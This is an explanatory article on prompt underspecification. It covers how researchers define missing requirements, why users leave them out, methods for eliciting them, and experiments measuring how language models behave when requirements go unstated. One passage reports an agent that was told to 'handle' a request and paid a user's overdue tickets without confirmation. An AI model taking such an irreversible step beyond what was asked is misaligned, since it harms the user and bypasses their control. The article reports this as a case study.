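# Prompt underspecification: how models handle requirements that users do not state

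## What a prompt leaves unsaid and why it matters

A prompt, the text that a person or program gives a large language model to obtain an output, is underspecified when it omits requirements that matter, so that several inconsistent outputs all comply with it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a travel-assistant prompt from the Internet. Its author told the model to act as a trip advisor, use a friendly and casual tone, clarify ambiguous preferences and not handle bookings, but did not mention visas or the weather. Suppose a user types "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July". One answer gives a cheerful itinerary for a week in Beijing, Xi'an and Shanghai. Another gives the same itinerary and advises the traveller to check the entry rules and the July weather. Both comply with the prompt, but only the second helps a traveller who has not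 thought about a visa.

Yang and colleagues drew up 20 requirements for the travel task. The original prompt doesn't mention several of them, including those on visas, weather, public transport, park rules and safety advice for people who travel alone. They note that no task has a fixed list of requirements, because priorities differ between developers and between applications. A prompt is therefore underspecified relative to somebody's requirements, and nobody can tell that it is underspecified just by reading it.

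| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A single checkable condition that an output should meet | "Mention visa rules for foreign trips" |
| Underspecification | The omission of requirements that matter, so that several inconsistent outputs all comply | A trip-advisor prompt with no line about visas |
| Ambiguity | Wording that a reader can take in more than one way | "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" (the football or the baseball team) |
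| Implied constraint | An unstated requirement that anyone can work out from the goal and common knowledge | Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash needs the car to get there too |

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) formalize the idea in *Position*. They represent a task by a space of possible outputs M, a set of explicit constraints C_exp that the user writes down, and a set of implicit constraints C_imp that the user intends but does not write. An output in M is acceptable if it satisfies every constraint in both sets. More outputs usually satisfy C_exp alone, and a prompt is underspecified when the user would reject some of these extra outputs. C_imp covers all of the user's unstated expectations, including those no reader could guess, so it is broader than "implied constraint" in the table.

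### Where authors draw the line between ambiguity and underspecification

Researchers do not use "ambiguous" and "underspecified" consistently. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, a set of reasoning problems with a piece removed, treat a request as a puzzle with variables, some known values, constraints that link the variables, and a target to solve for. A request is ambiguous if its wording fits several such puzzles, each of which has an answer. It is underspecified if the puzzle is clear but the known values and constraints do not determine the target. In their example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to find how many she has now. The question is clear, but y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1 cannot be solved without x₀, the number of eggs she started with. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, make the same distinction based on what is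 missing, which in their account is a fact about the case and never the user's intent.

This definition is precise enough to score a model against, but it fits the trip advisor badly. The prompt's author never stated what they wanted, and adding a number would not complete the itinerary. The narrow definition excludes this kind of omission.

Some other papers treat one term as a type of the other. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) list underspecification as one of "two types of ambiguity" in *LHAW*, a method for removing information from tasks given to agents (models that act through tools over many steps). Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) instead treat ambiguity as a type of underspecification in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*. They list four kinds of underspecified question: a missing component ("what's the capital?"), an unclear reference (the Giants question in the table),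 an undetermined perspective (whether a war "broke out" politically or militarily) and an undetermined standard (the "best" smartwatches). Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the words almost interchangeably in *Ambig-SWE* for coding tasks with missing information, and an earlier title of their paper had "ambiguity" in place of "underspecificity".

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) draws a distinction that seems more useful for building systems. It treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a property of a request together with its context, so the same sentence can be underspecified in one setting and adequate in another that supplies the missing details.

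Rates of underspecification depend on how it is defined, so they can be compared across papers only after checking what each paper counted. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle ran a classifier over four question-answering benchmarks and labelled between 15.9% and 53.4% of the questions underspecified. That count includes questions whose only problem is a word with two possible referents, which Li and colleagues would call ambiguous. The classifier also matched expert labels only 77% of the time.

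From here on, underspecification means that requirements are missing, and ambiguity means that the wording has more than one reading. A request can have both faults. Ambiguity is easier to notice because the competing readings can be found in the wording. An omission, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues point out, leaves no trace in the request.

### Why people leave requirements out

Most omission is a normal, efficient part of speech. People who share a background rely on it, and listeners fill in far more than the words contain. Wagner and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Paul Grice's work on cooperative conversation and to later studies that treat ambiguity as a form of compression. They also derive a lower bound on the length of an adequate description, L ≥ σ + Δ, where σ, the task's specificity, is the amount of information needed to specify an acceptable output, and Δ is the overhead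 of describing a specialised domain in a general-purpose language. More demanding requirements raise σ and so lengthen the description. The bound explains why nobody writes everything down, but it assumes an idealised model where shorter is always better, and it doesn't measure how much real users omit.

Some omissions are harmless. If a user who asks for "any reasonable color scheme" has no preference, variation between outputs is not a failure. Wagner and colleagues contrast this with delegation, where a manager who says "handle the deployment" has not formed a view on each detail but would still object to some choices. An observer can't tell the two cases apart. Yang and colleagues add that even a developer without a preference may want the application to behave the same way each time, so that its users learn what to expect.

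Familiarity with a task also leads users to omit requirements. An employee who writes "list top customers" may know that the company ranks customers by revenue, not by number of orders, and not think to say so. Pu and colleagues derived four categories of missing information from failures on 33 simulated office tasks, and one of them covers this kind of domain knowledge, business logic and jargon. Li and colleagues observe that users also often do not know what information the model lacks, and may not know what the task needs.

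Other users do not yet know what they want. Wagner and colleagues describe latent preferences, which people discover only when they see a result and dislike it. Writing a more careful prompt would not help these users, because they cannot state the requirement until they have a draft to react to.

The way developers write prompts also leaves requirements unstated. In the practice that Yang and colleagues call "minimal-specification", a developer starts with a short prompt, looks at some outputs, and adds an instruction whenever something goes wrong. They draw on earlier field research, including *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, for which Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 developers and concluded that writing prompts for software differs from traditional software development. The practice takes little effort, but it reveals only the failures that appear in the outputs the developer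 checks. A developer who tests the travel assistant only on domestic weekend trips will not notice that it omits visa reminders, because these are a conditional requirement, meaning one that applies only to some inputs. The assistant may break a rule against dangerous activities so rarely that no trial shows a violation. And a reader who does not know the city will not notice that the suggested sights are far apart.

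### Why the developer pays more than the end user

An end user who gets a poor answer can reply to it. A traveller whose itinerary lacks visa advice, for example, can ask about visas, and needs only one satisfactory answer. Developers cannot follow up in this way because they are absent when the prompt runs. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Imani and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical developer's prompt as a fixed string with placeholders that the program fills at runtime. One of its examples, from an open-source data tool, gives the model a list of search results and asks it to pick a link from "a reputable website" and return only that link. The prompt does not define "reputable", so the model has to interpret the word anew for every query sent through the tool.

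The contrast has limits, because end users can correct only what they notice, and the traveller who most needs a visa reminder is the least likely to ask for one. It also weakens when a model takes actions instead of writing text. She and colleagues give the case of a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request and finds that it has paid overdue tickets, although rejecting the request or asking for confirmation would have fitted the instruction equally well. One person's request can then do as much harm as a flaw in an application, because a payment is harder to undo than a written answer.

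### What a model can do with a gap

When a prompt leaves out a requirement, a model can fill the gap silently, state the assumption it is making, ask the user, or decline the task. An agent with tools may be able to look up the missing information instead.

Both itineraries fill the gap silently, with no note that the prompt left the matter open. Models fill gaps correctly often enough to make this attractive (in 41.1% of cases, by the strict standard of Yang and colleagues), but a wrong guess looks the same as a right one. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 tool-use tasks, five models and four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tool calls. Each task had a full version and versions with an unclear or missing goal, context or constraint. When constraints were unclear or missing, agents finished the work almost as often as before (2.1 percentage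 points less), but their compliance with the original constraints fell by 73.0 points. Part of that fall follows from the design, since the evaluators scored agents against rules that some versions left out. Still, anyone who checked only whether the tasks were finished would have noticed almost nothing wrong.

A model can make its guess visible by adding a sentence that states the assumption. The trip advisor could write that it assumes the traveller already has a visa, and the traveller could object. This works only if someone reads the sentence and the format has room for it. The search-link prompt above demands a bare link, so a model cannot state an assumption or ask a question without breaking an explicit instruction.

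Asking the user a question, such as which passport they hold, replaces a guess with a fact, provided that somebody is there to answer. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the person, delays the work, and erodes trust when done too often. Whether a question is worth these drawbacks depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much damage a wrong guess would do.

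Declining can cover the whole request or one part of it. For the problem about Janet's eggs, the correct reply is that it can't be answered as stated. A travel assistant might plan the week but decline to advise on entry requirements, and an agent can hold back a payment until someone confirms it. Declining leaves work unfinished, which benchmarks may record as failure even when it was the right course. AM-Bench, whose agents received no reply to their questions, notes that a run awaiting necessary clarification can be appropriate even though the task remains incomplete.

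### The same problem in software and in trained classifiers

Software specifications written in prose have always had this problem. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) examines documents that define message formats in a formal notation and the handling of messages in English. The formal part allows an enormous number of valid messages, and the English part prescribes no clear behaviour for some of them, even though each sentence may be correct, as each line of the trip-advisor prompt is. A programmer who implements the protocol has to choose a behaviour for those messages, and the code then normally repeats it, so a tester can find it and a colleague can dispute it. With a prompt, nobody has to make that choice in advance, and the model may fill the same gap differently for different travellers.

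D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) give the standard account for trained classifiers in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. These predictors perform similarly on data like the training data but can behave very differently in use. The paper's examples include medical imaging and clinical risk prediction from health records. Google Research's summary of the work, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, notes that behaviour can vary even between training runs. Like an underspecified prompt, the data and test score do not fully specify the predictor that the builders wanted.

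A prompt is easier to fix than a training pipeline, since a developer who notices the visa problem can add a line about it in a minute. But a prompt is also less stable. Yang and colleagues point out that developers revise prompts often and with little version control, while providers update the models, sometimes without notice. The application depends on the model's default behaviour for anything the prompt does not cover, and the developer may not control when that behaviour changes.

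## Finding the requirements nobody has written down

To find out what a prompt leaves to the model's default behaviour, a developer needs a list of requirements to compare it with. Such a list is hard to write because people judge outputs by many expectations they have never put into words. Software engineers call drawing out these expectations "requirements elicitation".

Yang and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it. They built lists of requirements for three tasks (travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of code) and used a language model for most of the drafting.

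### Three places to look

The researchers first collected prompts published by Anthropic, Google and the makers of popular custom chatbots, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extract the requirements each one stated. This method takes little effort, and it records what some developer cared enough to write down. For the travel task, it produced requirements such as using a friendly tone and not handling bookings, but it could not produce the missing visa requirement.

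Brainstorming can find requirements that developers have not written down. GPT-4o had to come up with ways an answer might fail and propose a requirement to prevent each failure. It had to look for behaviours whose absence would frustrate users, such as a reminder or warning. This imitates experts who anticipate how a system will go wrong before anyone uses it.

The remaining source was faulty outputs. Yang and colleagues ran the collected prompts on 30 inputs per task with three small models, then had GPT-4o criticize the answers and write general requirements that the answers had missed. Small models make more mistakes, so their outputs can reveal more requirements, though a stronger model may never make some of those mistakes.

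The instructions to GPT-4o also define a usable requirement. It tests exactly one thing, and someone could almost write it as a true-or-false condition in code. It applies to the task in general rather than to one input, but is not so general that it would fit any task. "The output should be interesting" fails because it is subjective. A demand for examples in fewer than 280 characters fails because it combines two conditions, and when an output fails, the verdict does not show which one it broke.

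### From candidates to a list of 60

To remove near duplicates, Yang and colleagues turned each requirement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They dropped a requirement if its cosine similarity to another on the list was above 0.9, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. This left 38 candidates for travel advice, 39 for product descriptions and 40 for code explanations. They then removed requirements that fitted only one input, such as explaining how a product improves karaoke for a certain age group.

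For each task, three annotators had up to 20 minutes to each choose up to ten requirements they considered most important. A requirement stayed on the list if at least one annotator chose it. Requirements taken from existing prompts stayed regardless, because a developer had already approved them. Each task ended up with 20 requirements, for a total of 60.

Error analysis supplied 41.7% of the final list, existing prompts 35% and brainstorming 23.3%. These shares can't be used to rank the three methods, because one of them bypassed the vote. Conditional requirements make up 40% of the whole list but only 14.3% of the requirements from existing prompts (3 of 21), compared with 21 of the 39 from the other two sources. A developer who borrows requirements from other people's prompts will therefore probably pick up the general rules and miss most of the special cases.

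The selection rule is the weak point of the procedure, because it keeps a requirement even if only one of the three annotators considers it important. Yang and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, because stakeholders have different priorities, and they claim only that their requirements are plausible. Someone found each requirement on the list important when they saw it written down, but that doesn't establish that any given user of a travel assistant had it in mind and left it unsaid.

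The vote has two further problems. The annotators, whom the researchers recruited from their own contacts, chose from a list of candidates and did not write their own, so they could not add an expectation that the list had missed. For the code task, all three annotators were computer science doctoral students, while the original prompt was meant for readers with minimal coding knowledge. They could judge whether an explanation was correct, but they were not well placed to say what a beginner needs.

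### From "make it useful for families" to three requirements

Suppose a manager asks a developer to make a travel assistant for family holidays "useful for families". Nobody can check an output against that instruction, and other companies' prompts may be no more specific, saying only "family-friendly". The developer will learn more by asking a few parents what is wrong with a draft itinerary, and can then turn each complaint into a requirement.

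| A parent's complaint | Requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| "We'd be exhausted by lunchtime" | Each day contains at most three planned activities | Always |
| "There's nothing here for the children" | Each day includes at least one activity designed for children | Always |
| "How would we get a pushchair up there?" | If the user mentions a child under three, the answer states whether each suggested sight is accessible with a pushchair | Only when the user mentions a child under three |

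A script could check the limit on activities if the itinerary has a fixed format. The other two need a human or a model as the validator. The wording of the last requirement has to include its condition, because otherwise a validator would fail every itinerary for a family with teenagers.

The developer, however, added the number in "three activities" to make the parent's complaint checkable, and should ask the parents about it before treating it as their requirement. These requirements also don't cover everything the manager wants, since families may care about prices, meal times or shared rooms too.

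### What experts, lay users and models notice

A developer could have a model write the whole list instead of asking parents. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) compared the criteria that people and models write. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and five lay users in each field who had previously received help from such professionals. Each participant read three prompts from the field and wrote criteria for a good answer, then read three model outputs for each prompt and revised or added criteria. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same exercise.

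The experts wrote requirements that the prompt did not suggest. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar and at least 10% each for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A model-written requirement called for "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars, but readers could disagree about what counts as detailed.

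The counts show the same difference. Before seeing any output, dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the client follow-up questions, while lay users and models wrote none. Models wrote twice as many criteria as dietitians about dietary information (10.0 against 5.0), so a long list from a model can still miss what matters. Lay users paid more attention to presentation, averaging 1.8 criteria on visual formatting for the nutrition prompts before seeing an answer, while dietitians wrote none until they had read the outputs.

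The groups also responded differently to faulty outputs. When an answer recommended diets that one dietitian considered harmful, she added a requirement to exclude the paleo diet and carb cycling. The models mostly turned features of the outputs into criteria and added none for what was missing or wrong. Some of these criteria contradicted the experts'. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, whereas a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the next steps.

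This is a warning for anyone who uses a model to analyse errors, although Yang and colleagues' instruction to criticize the outputs first may reduce the problem. Szymanski and colleagues used models from August 2024 with a deliberately minimal prompt, so current models with fuller instructions would probably do better. The human groups were small, and the study did not test whether anyone's criteria lead to more reliable evaluations. It does provide fairly good evidence that each group overlooks some criteria, so a list from only one group will be incomplete.

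### Requirements that people find only by reading outputs

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their requirements before they see any output, so that a fluent answer does not lower or change their standards. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found reason to doubt that people can write all their requirements at that stage. They watched nine practitioners who had built applications on language models use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, generates a validator for each and asks the user to grade outputs as good or bad. The prompt under test extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets.

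The participants needed criteria to grade, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, required the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with an exception. After seeing how often exceptions occurred, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

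It's hard to say whether those two had discovered what they wanted or had lowered their standard to fit the model. Szymanski and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own results. After reading outputs, their experts, lay users and models began to write criteria about features the outputs already had, such as a bulleted list of foods. Such a requirement may be a latent preference or just a description of a draft that looked good.

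Both studies can be right about the order of work. An expert who writes requirements first records professional standards before any output can influence them. Reading outputs afterwards exposes omissions that nobody would have predicted, and one of Shankar and colleagues' participants thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. It seems sensible to do both in that order and mark which requirements came later. A developer can then show the later ones to people who have read a different model's outputs. Any that these people don't care about, such as the bulleted list, were probably never requirements.

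Drift may also be smaller when experts have more time. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) is an ethnographic study of a team that built a chatbot with pedagogy experts. The team briefed the experts on the project's goals and on the use of a model as a judge, and drew up criteria with them over several sessions. When the experts later used the chatbot, they reported usability problems but made no major structural changes to the criteria. The study covers only one team, so the sessions may not be the reason the criteria kept their structure.

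The developers on that team looked for criteria on which the models they were comparing scored differently. Such criteria help in choosing a model, but identical scores are a poor reason to delete a requirement. A rule against recommending dangerous activities is still needed even if every candidate model follows it today, because the next version may not.

### Letting a model conduct the interview

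Most developers cannot hold several sessions with experts, and many people find it tiring to describe their own preferences. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested having GPT-4 ask the questions. The 388 participants each specified a task in one of three domains: which articles to recommend to them, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. Some wrote a short paragraph, while others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked yes-or-no questions, asked open-ended questions or invented borderline cases for them to judge. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would decide new cases, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to the person's actual answer.

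The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded getting the information quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs in every domain, although the sample was too small to confirm this in the moral domain. Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less.

The email task shows why a written description can mislead. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". An invented borderline case could have exposed the mistake in the rule. On this task, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person, though Li, Tamkin and colleagues say this may be noise.

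This kind of interview produces a transcript, which the developer still has to break into individual requirements. The experiment also tested how well a model could predict yes-or-no judgments, and a travel itinerary can go wrong in many more ways than an email address.

*Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole prompts. Its system, PAWNI, uses eight agents to interview a user, draw on stored knowledge of the field and draft a prompt with up to 18 elements, such as context and output format. Four people tried it on complex tasks. Their prompts contained 42% of the assessed elements when they worked alone and 91% with the system. All four got a satisfactory output in one turn with PAWNI, compared with one to twelve turns without it. Sankar and colleagues call these results exploratory. The 91% is especially weak evidence that PAWNI finds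 unstated requirements, because the system is designed to fill in those elements, and a prompt can contain all of them and still omit a specific requirement such as visas.

### Teaching people to write requirements

In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 30 novice prompt writers to practise either stating requirements or standard prompt-engineering techniques. Before and after training, each novice saw a finished application and had to write a prompt that would reproduce it. The application was either a simple game or a chatbot, such as a trip advisor, shown with example conversations. Experts had prepared a reference list of requirements for each application. The score averaged the share of these requirements that the novice's prompt described correctly and the share of the desired features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

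The training in requirements corrected errors of omission, where a requirement is missing, and errors of commission, where it is wrong or vague. A chatbot gave hints about the learner's mistakes, for example by asking what belonged at the top of the game board when the learner had forgotten the title. When the learner got a requirement right, the system showed an expert's wording of it. The system also built games from the faulty requirements, following wrong ones exactly and deliberately misinterpreting vague ones, so that learners could see the consequences.

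Scores rose by 20% in this group and by 1% in the group with standard training. A prompt optimizer, a program that rewrites prompts automatically, improved the prompts but did not close the gap between the groups. Ma and colleagues also found that the quality of the requirements correlated strongly with the quality of the outputs.

The study is good evidence that people can learn to put requirements into words, though with only 30 participants the size of the gain is uncertain. It provides less evidence about whether people can learn to find requirements, because the examples contained every requirement on the reference list. The learners could work from these examples as a developer works from a client's demonstration, but a developer whose client has only a vague wish has nothing similar to work from.

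### Invented requirements, overlaps and disagreements

A model asked to list requirements will produce some even if nobody holds them. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an automatic tool that derives checks from a prompt's revision history. For a prompt that wrote product descriptions, SPADE produced nine checks, including a function that searched for phrases such as "never order". SPADE's checks caught 49% of the bad outputs, while four EvalGen checks based on criteria the researchers chose caught 73%. Both sets also rejected 39% of the good outputs. The researchers were judging their own tool, so the margin may not carry over to other prompts. On a medical prompt, the two tools caught the same share of bad outputs, but SPADE added an unnecessary check for a neutral tone.

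Sankar and colleagues call it "hallucinating requirements" when a system infers constraints the user never stated. The term is fair when a tool adds constraints to a prompt without showing the user. It seems too harsh for Yang and colleagues' method, in which a model only proposes candidates and people choose among them. But human review is not a complete safeguard. Eight of the nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study were pleasantly surprised at how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. They may have recognised expectations they already held, or simply agreed with sensible suggestions, and they may be unable to tell which.

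Automatic filtering by similarity of wording misses some overlaps because it does not detect when one requirement implies another. Yang and colleagues' final list for product descriptions includes one requirement for at least 500 characters and another for at least 1,000 if possible. Any description that meets the second also meets the first, so an average over the whole list counts length twice. A developer can find such overlaps by checking, for each pair of requirements, whether an output could meet the first but fail the second, and the reverse. The same check reveals pairs that no output could satisfy together. A list of 20 requirements has 190 pairs, which one person can check in an afternoon.

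The list for travel advice has a different fault. Taken literally, one item requires every response to include a section on safety for people who travel alone, even when the advice is for a family of five.

Disagreement between people is harder to resolve, and sometimes the wording hides it. All nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted no hashtags among the extracted entities. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model should not extract Nike at all. Another wanted the company's name without the symbol. The tool gave both participants the same check for the symbol, which suited only the second. Attaching a passing and a failing example output to each requirement would have exposed the difference.

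In other cases people understand each other and still want different things. Two of the teachers in Szymanski and colleagues' study read the same explanations of quadratic equations. One then asked for the implications of the discriminant, the part of the quadratic formula that shows how many real solutions exist, and the other wanted no description of what the discriminant does. If they had different students in mind, two conditional requirements could serve both teachers. Otherwise whoever is responsible for the application has to decide. A majority vote would be quick, but it would remove a requirement that only one specialist knows enough to raise, which is an argument for Yang and colleagues' one-vote rule. Some of Szymanski and colleagues' participants deliberately left criteria broad where they thought people needed to discuss them further. A developer can list these criteria as open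 questions, as long as nobody builds a validator for them yet.

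## Measuring what a model does when requirements are missing

With a list of requirements in hand, a developer can test which of them the model meets without any instruction. Reading a few outputs is an unreliable way to do this. Yang and colleagues give a formula for N, the number of outputs a developer must read to have a probability p_s of noticing at least one violation:

N = log(1 − p_s) / log(1 − p_relevant × p_violated × p_noticed)

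Here p_relevant is the chance that the requirement applies to an input, p_violated is the chance that the model then violates it, and p_noticed is the chance that the reader sees the violation. If visa rules matter for 20% of travel questions and the assistant omits them half the time, even a reader who notices every omission must read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A developer would have to read a new batch after each change to the prompt or the model.

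Validators can do most of this reading. A validator is a script or a model-based judge that decides whether an output meets a specific requirement, and the satisfaction rate is the share of outputs that meet it. Researchers have used this kind of automatic scoring in three designs that compare outputs produced with and without a piece of information.

| Design | Starting point | What the researchers change | Standard for the output |
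|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | A list of requirements | Which requirements the prompt contains | Every requirement on the list |
| Remove | Complete requests | They delete or blur some of the information | The complete request |
| Restore | Requests with something missing | They add the missing information | The answer accepted for the original request |

### Withholding requirements and checking them anyway

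Yang and colleagues put the 20 requirements for each task in random order and treated the list as a circle. The first prompt contains requirements 1 to 10, the second contains 2 to 11, and so on, until the twentieth contains 20 and 1 to 9. If the visa requirement is number 12, prompts 3 to 12 include it and the other ten omit it. Every prompt has the same one-line task description and ten requirements, so the prompts with and without the visa requirement are similar in length.

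Each model answered 100 test inputs under each prompt. The validators checked every answer against all 20 requirements, including the ten that the prompt omitted. For one model, this gives ten satisfaction rates for the visa advice requirement from prompts that state it and ten from prompts that omit it.

The rotation keeps neighbouring requirements together. Requirement 13 appears in nine of the ten prompts that contain number 12, but in only one of the ten that omit it. If number 12 asks for a visa reminder, and number 13 asks for a weather warning but also makes visa reminders more likely, the measured effect of number 12 will include that gain. The random order should stop this from biasing the average over 60 requirements, but the result for any single requirement deserves more caution.

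To build the validators, the researchers had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write either a Python script or a step-by-step checking plan for each requirement. GPT-4.1 mini carried out the plans. One person reviewed 1,095 verdicts, with up to ten passes and ten failures per requirement, and agreed with 95.6% of them. Sampling failures separately was sensible, because a random sample would contain hardly any for a requirement that the tested model nearly always meets. But a review by one person can't show whether two people would agree about what counts as "culturally sensitive", for example.

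The main experiment used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Omitting a requirement from the prompt lowered the rate at which the models satisfied it by 22.6 points on average and 93.1 points at worst. Yang and colleagues say a model "guessed" an omitted requirement if it met it at least 98% of the time. This happened in 41.1% of cases, where a case is one requirement under one combination of model and prompt. o3-mini guessed the requirement in 44.7% of its cases, about a fifth more often than Llama. For 65% of the requirements, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a correct guess.

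| Kind of requirement | Number on the list | Share of cases guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 36 | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 24 | 22.9% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 14 | 40.0% |
| From error analysis | 25 | 21.5% |

The models were good at meeting requirements that suit almost any task, such as opening with a short summary, but much worse at conditional ones, such as weather warnings. Yang and colleagues suggest that providers train widely useful formats into their models. The result is consistent with that explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it. The figure for format is also based on only five requirements.

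The overall 41.1% depends heavily on how the researchers collected the list of requirements. It is the average of the rates for the three sources, weighted by the number of requirements from each. The largest share came from error analysis, which looked for things that smaller models had failed to do, so the low rate for that source is partly a result of the method. If the list had contained only requirements from existing prompts, the same models would have guessed 65.2% of them. The overall figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much a model will guess in another application. The differences between kinds of requirement probably generalize better. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on health advice and lesson plans, the same three kinds (format, always applicable, written by developers) were again easier to guess.

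### How the scoring rules move the figures

The 98% cut-off is so strict that a model mentioning visas in 97 of 100 answers counts as having failed to guess, just like one that never mentions them. So 41.1% understates how often models do what the developer wants. In the health and lesson tasks, models met omitted requirements in 59.5% of outputs on average but reached the cut-off in only 25.1% of cases. When the prompt included the requirements, models met them in 83.6% of outputs on average.

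Whether the strict standard is appropriate depends on the application. A 3% failure rate may not matter when the requirement is a friendly tone, but for visa advice it would leave 300 of every 10,000 foreign travellers uninformed. Testing a prompt on 100 inputs is also too little to confirm such a high success rate, because two failures in 100 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%.

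A second rule works in the opposite direction. When a requirement does not apply to an input, the validator counts it as met. If a is the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, and r is the share of those inputs on which the model meets it, then

satisfaction rate = 1 − a(1 − r)

Suppose that 20% of the test questions concern foreign trips. A model that never mentions visas still scores 80%, and one that mentions them for 90% of foreign trips scores 98% and passes. If a requirement applies to only 2% of inputs, a model can score 98% without ever meeting it. The 22.9% for conditional requirements is therefore inflated. The rule also understates the effect of leaving a requirement out. A fall of 50 points among foreign trips would appear as a fall of 10, so 22.6 points is probably an underestimate for the inputs where the requirements apply.

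The two rules push the headline 41.1% in opposite directions, and the published averages don't show which has the larger effect. A developer can avoid the second problem by testing visa advice only on questions about foreign trips.

Validator mistakes matter most near the 98% cut-off. A validator that wrongly failed 3% of good answers would keep even a perfect model below it. Such mistakes seem rare on average, because satisfaction rates averaged 98.7% when a prompt contained just one requirement.

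### The rest of the prompt changes the guess

Models also meet requirements less consistently when the prompt omits them. The satisfaction rate for an omitted requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across prompts, more than twice that for a stated requirement. The prompts differed only in which other requirements they included. A developer who adds a line about tone could therefore lose the visa reminders that the model gave by default.

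Some of the variation among included requirements came from conflicts between them. Yang and colleagues removed every requirement whose rate fell by more than five points when another specific requirement was in the prompt. The standard deviation was then 0.8 points for included requirements and either 7.1 or 7.9 points for omitted ones (the paper gives both figures). Safety advice for solo travelers varied widely even though it conflicted with no other requirement.

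The ratio between these figures exaggerates the contrast because a rate close to 100% has little room to vary. With 100 outputs, chance alone can also produce a standard deviation of up to about 5 points around a rate of 60%, but only 1.4 points around 98%. Neither effect seems large enough to explain the whole 8.9 points.

Without a list of requirements, a developer often can't find the gaps by running one prompt several times and checking whether the outputs disagree. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that coding models frequently settle on a single interpretation of a vague task, so the outputs agree even though requirements are missing.

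### Do the results hold for newer models?

The three models in the main experiment date from August 2024 to January 2025. The researchers say their results also hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the rotation with the leading models of 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date. Two recent papers do test newer models, though, comparing what they do when they are told what the output must contain and when they are not.

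*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests models on problems about a user's preferences. The model has to choose the right kind of response, such as acting or asking a question, and include the content that an automatic checker requires. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced an acceptable response 50.79% of the time by default and 94.40% of the time when the instructions described the required content. Claude and Gemini models also improved with that description.

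In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), explicit requirements had a smaller effect, lowering the average reply failure rate across eight models from 0.52 to 0.43. Claude Opus 5 had the highest default failure rate and improved the most, from 0.72 to 0.53. A notice about the reader that didn't state the requirements lowered the average only to 0.50.

So even the strongest recent models often omit content that nobody has asked for. Neither paper reports how often these models would guess the 60 requirements on Yang and colleagues' list. A checker's rules may also be harder to guess from common knowledge than a traveller's needs.

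The withholding design can measure a model's default behaviour on any point the researchers think to list, but it can't show that users care about that point. The assessment is also based on a single output, so an assistant that reasonably asks for the traveller's nationality before discussing visas may fail the visa check.

### Removing information from complete requests

Deep research agents plan a series of searches, read the results and write a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) begins with a study of what people leave out when they use one. Three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science used the agent DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks. When a report did not meet their expectations, they rewrote and resubmitted the question until one did.

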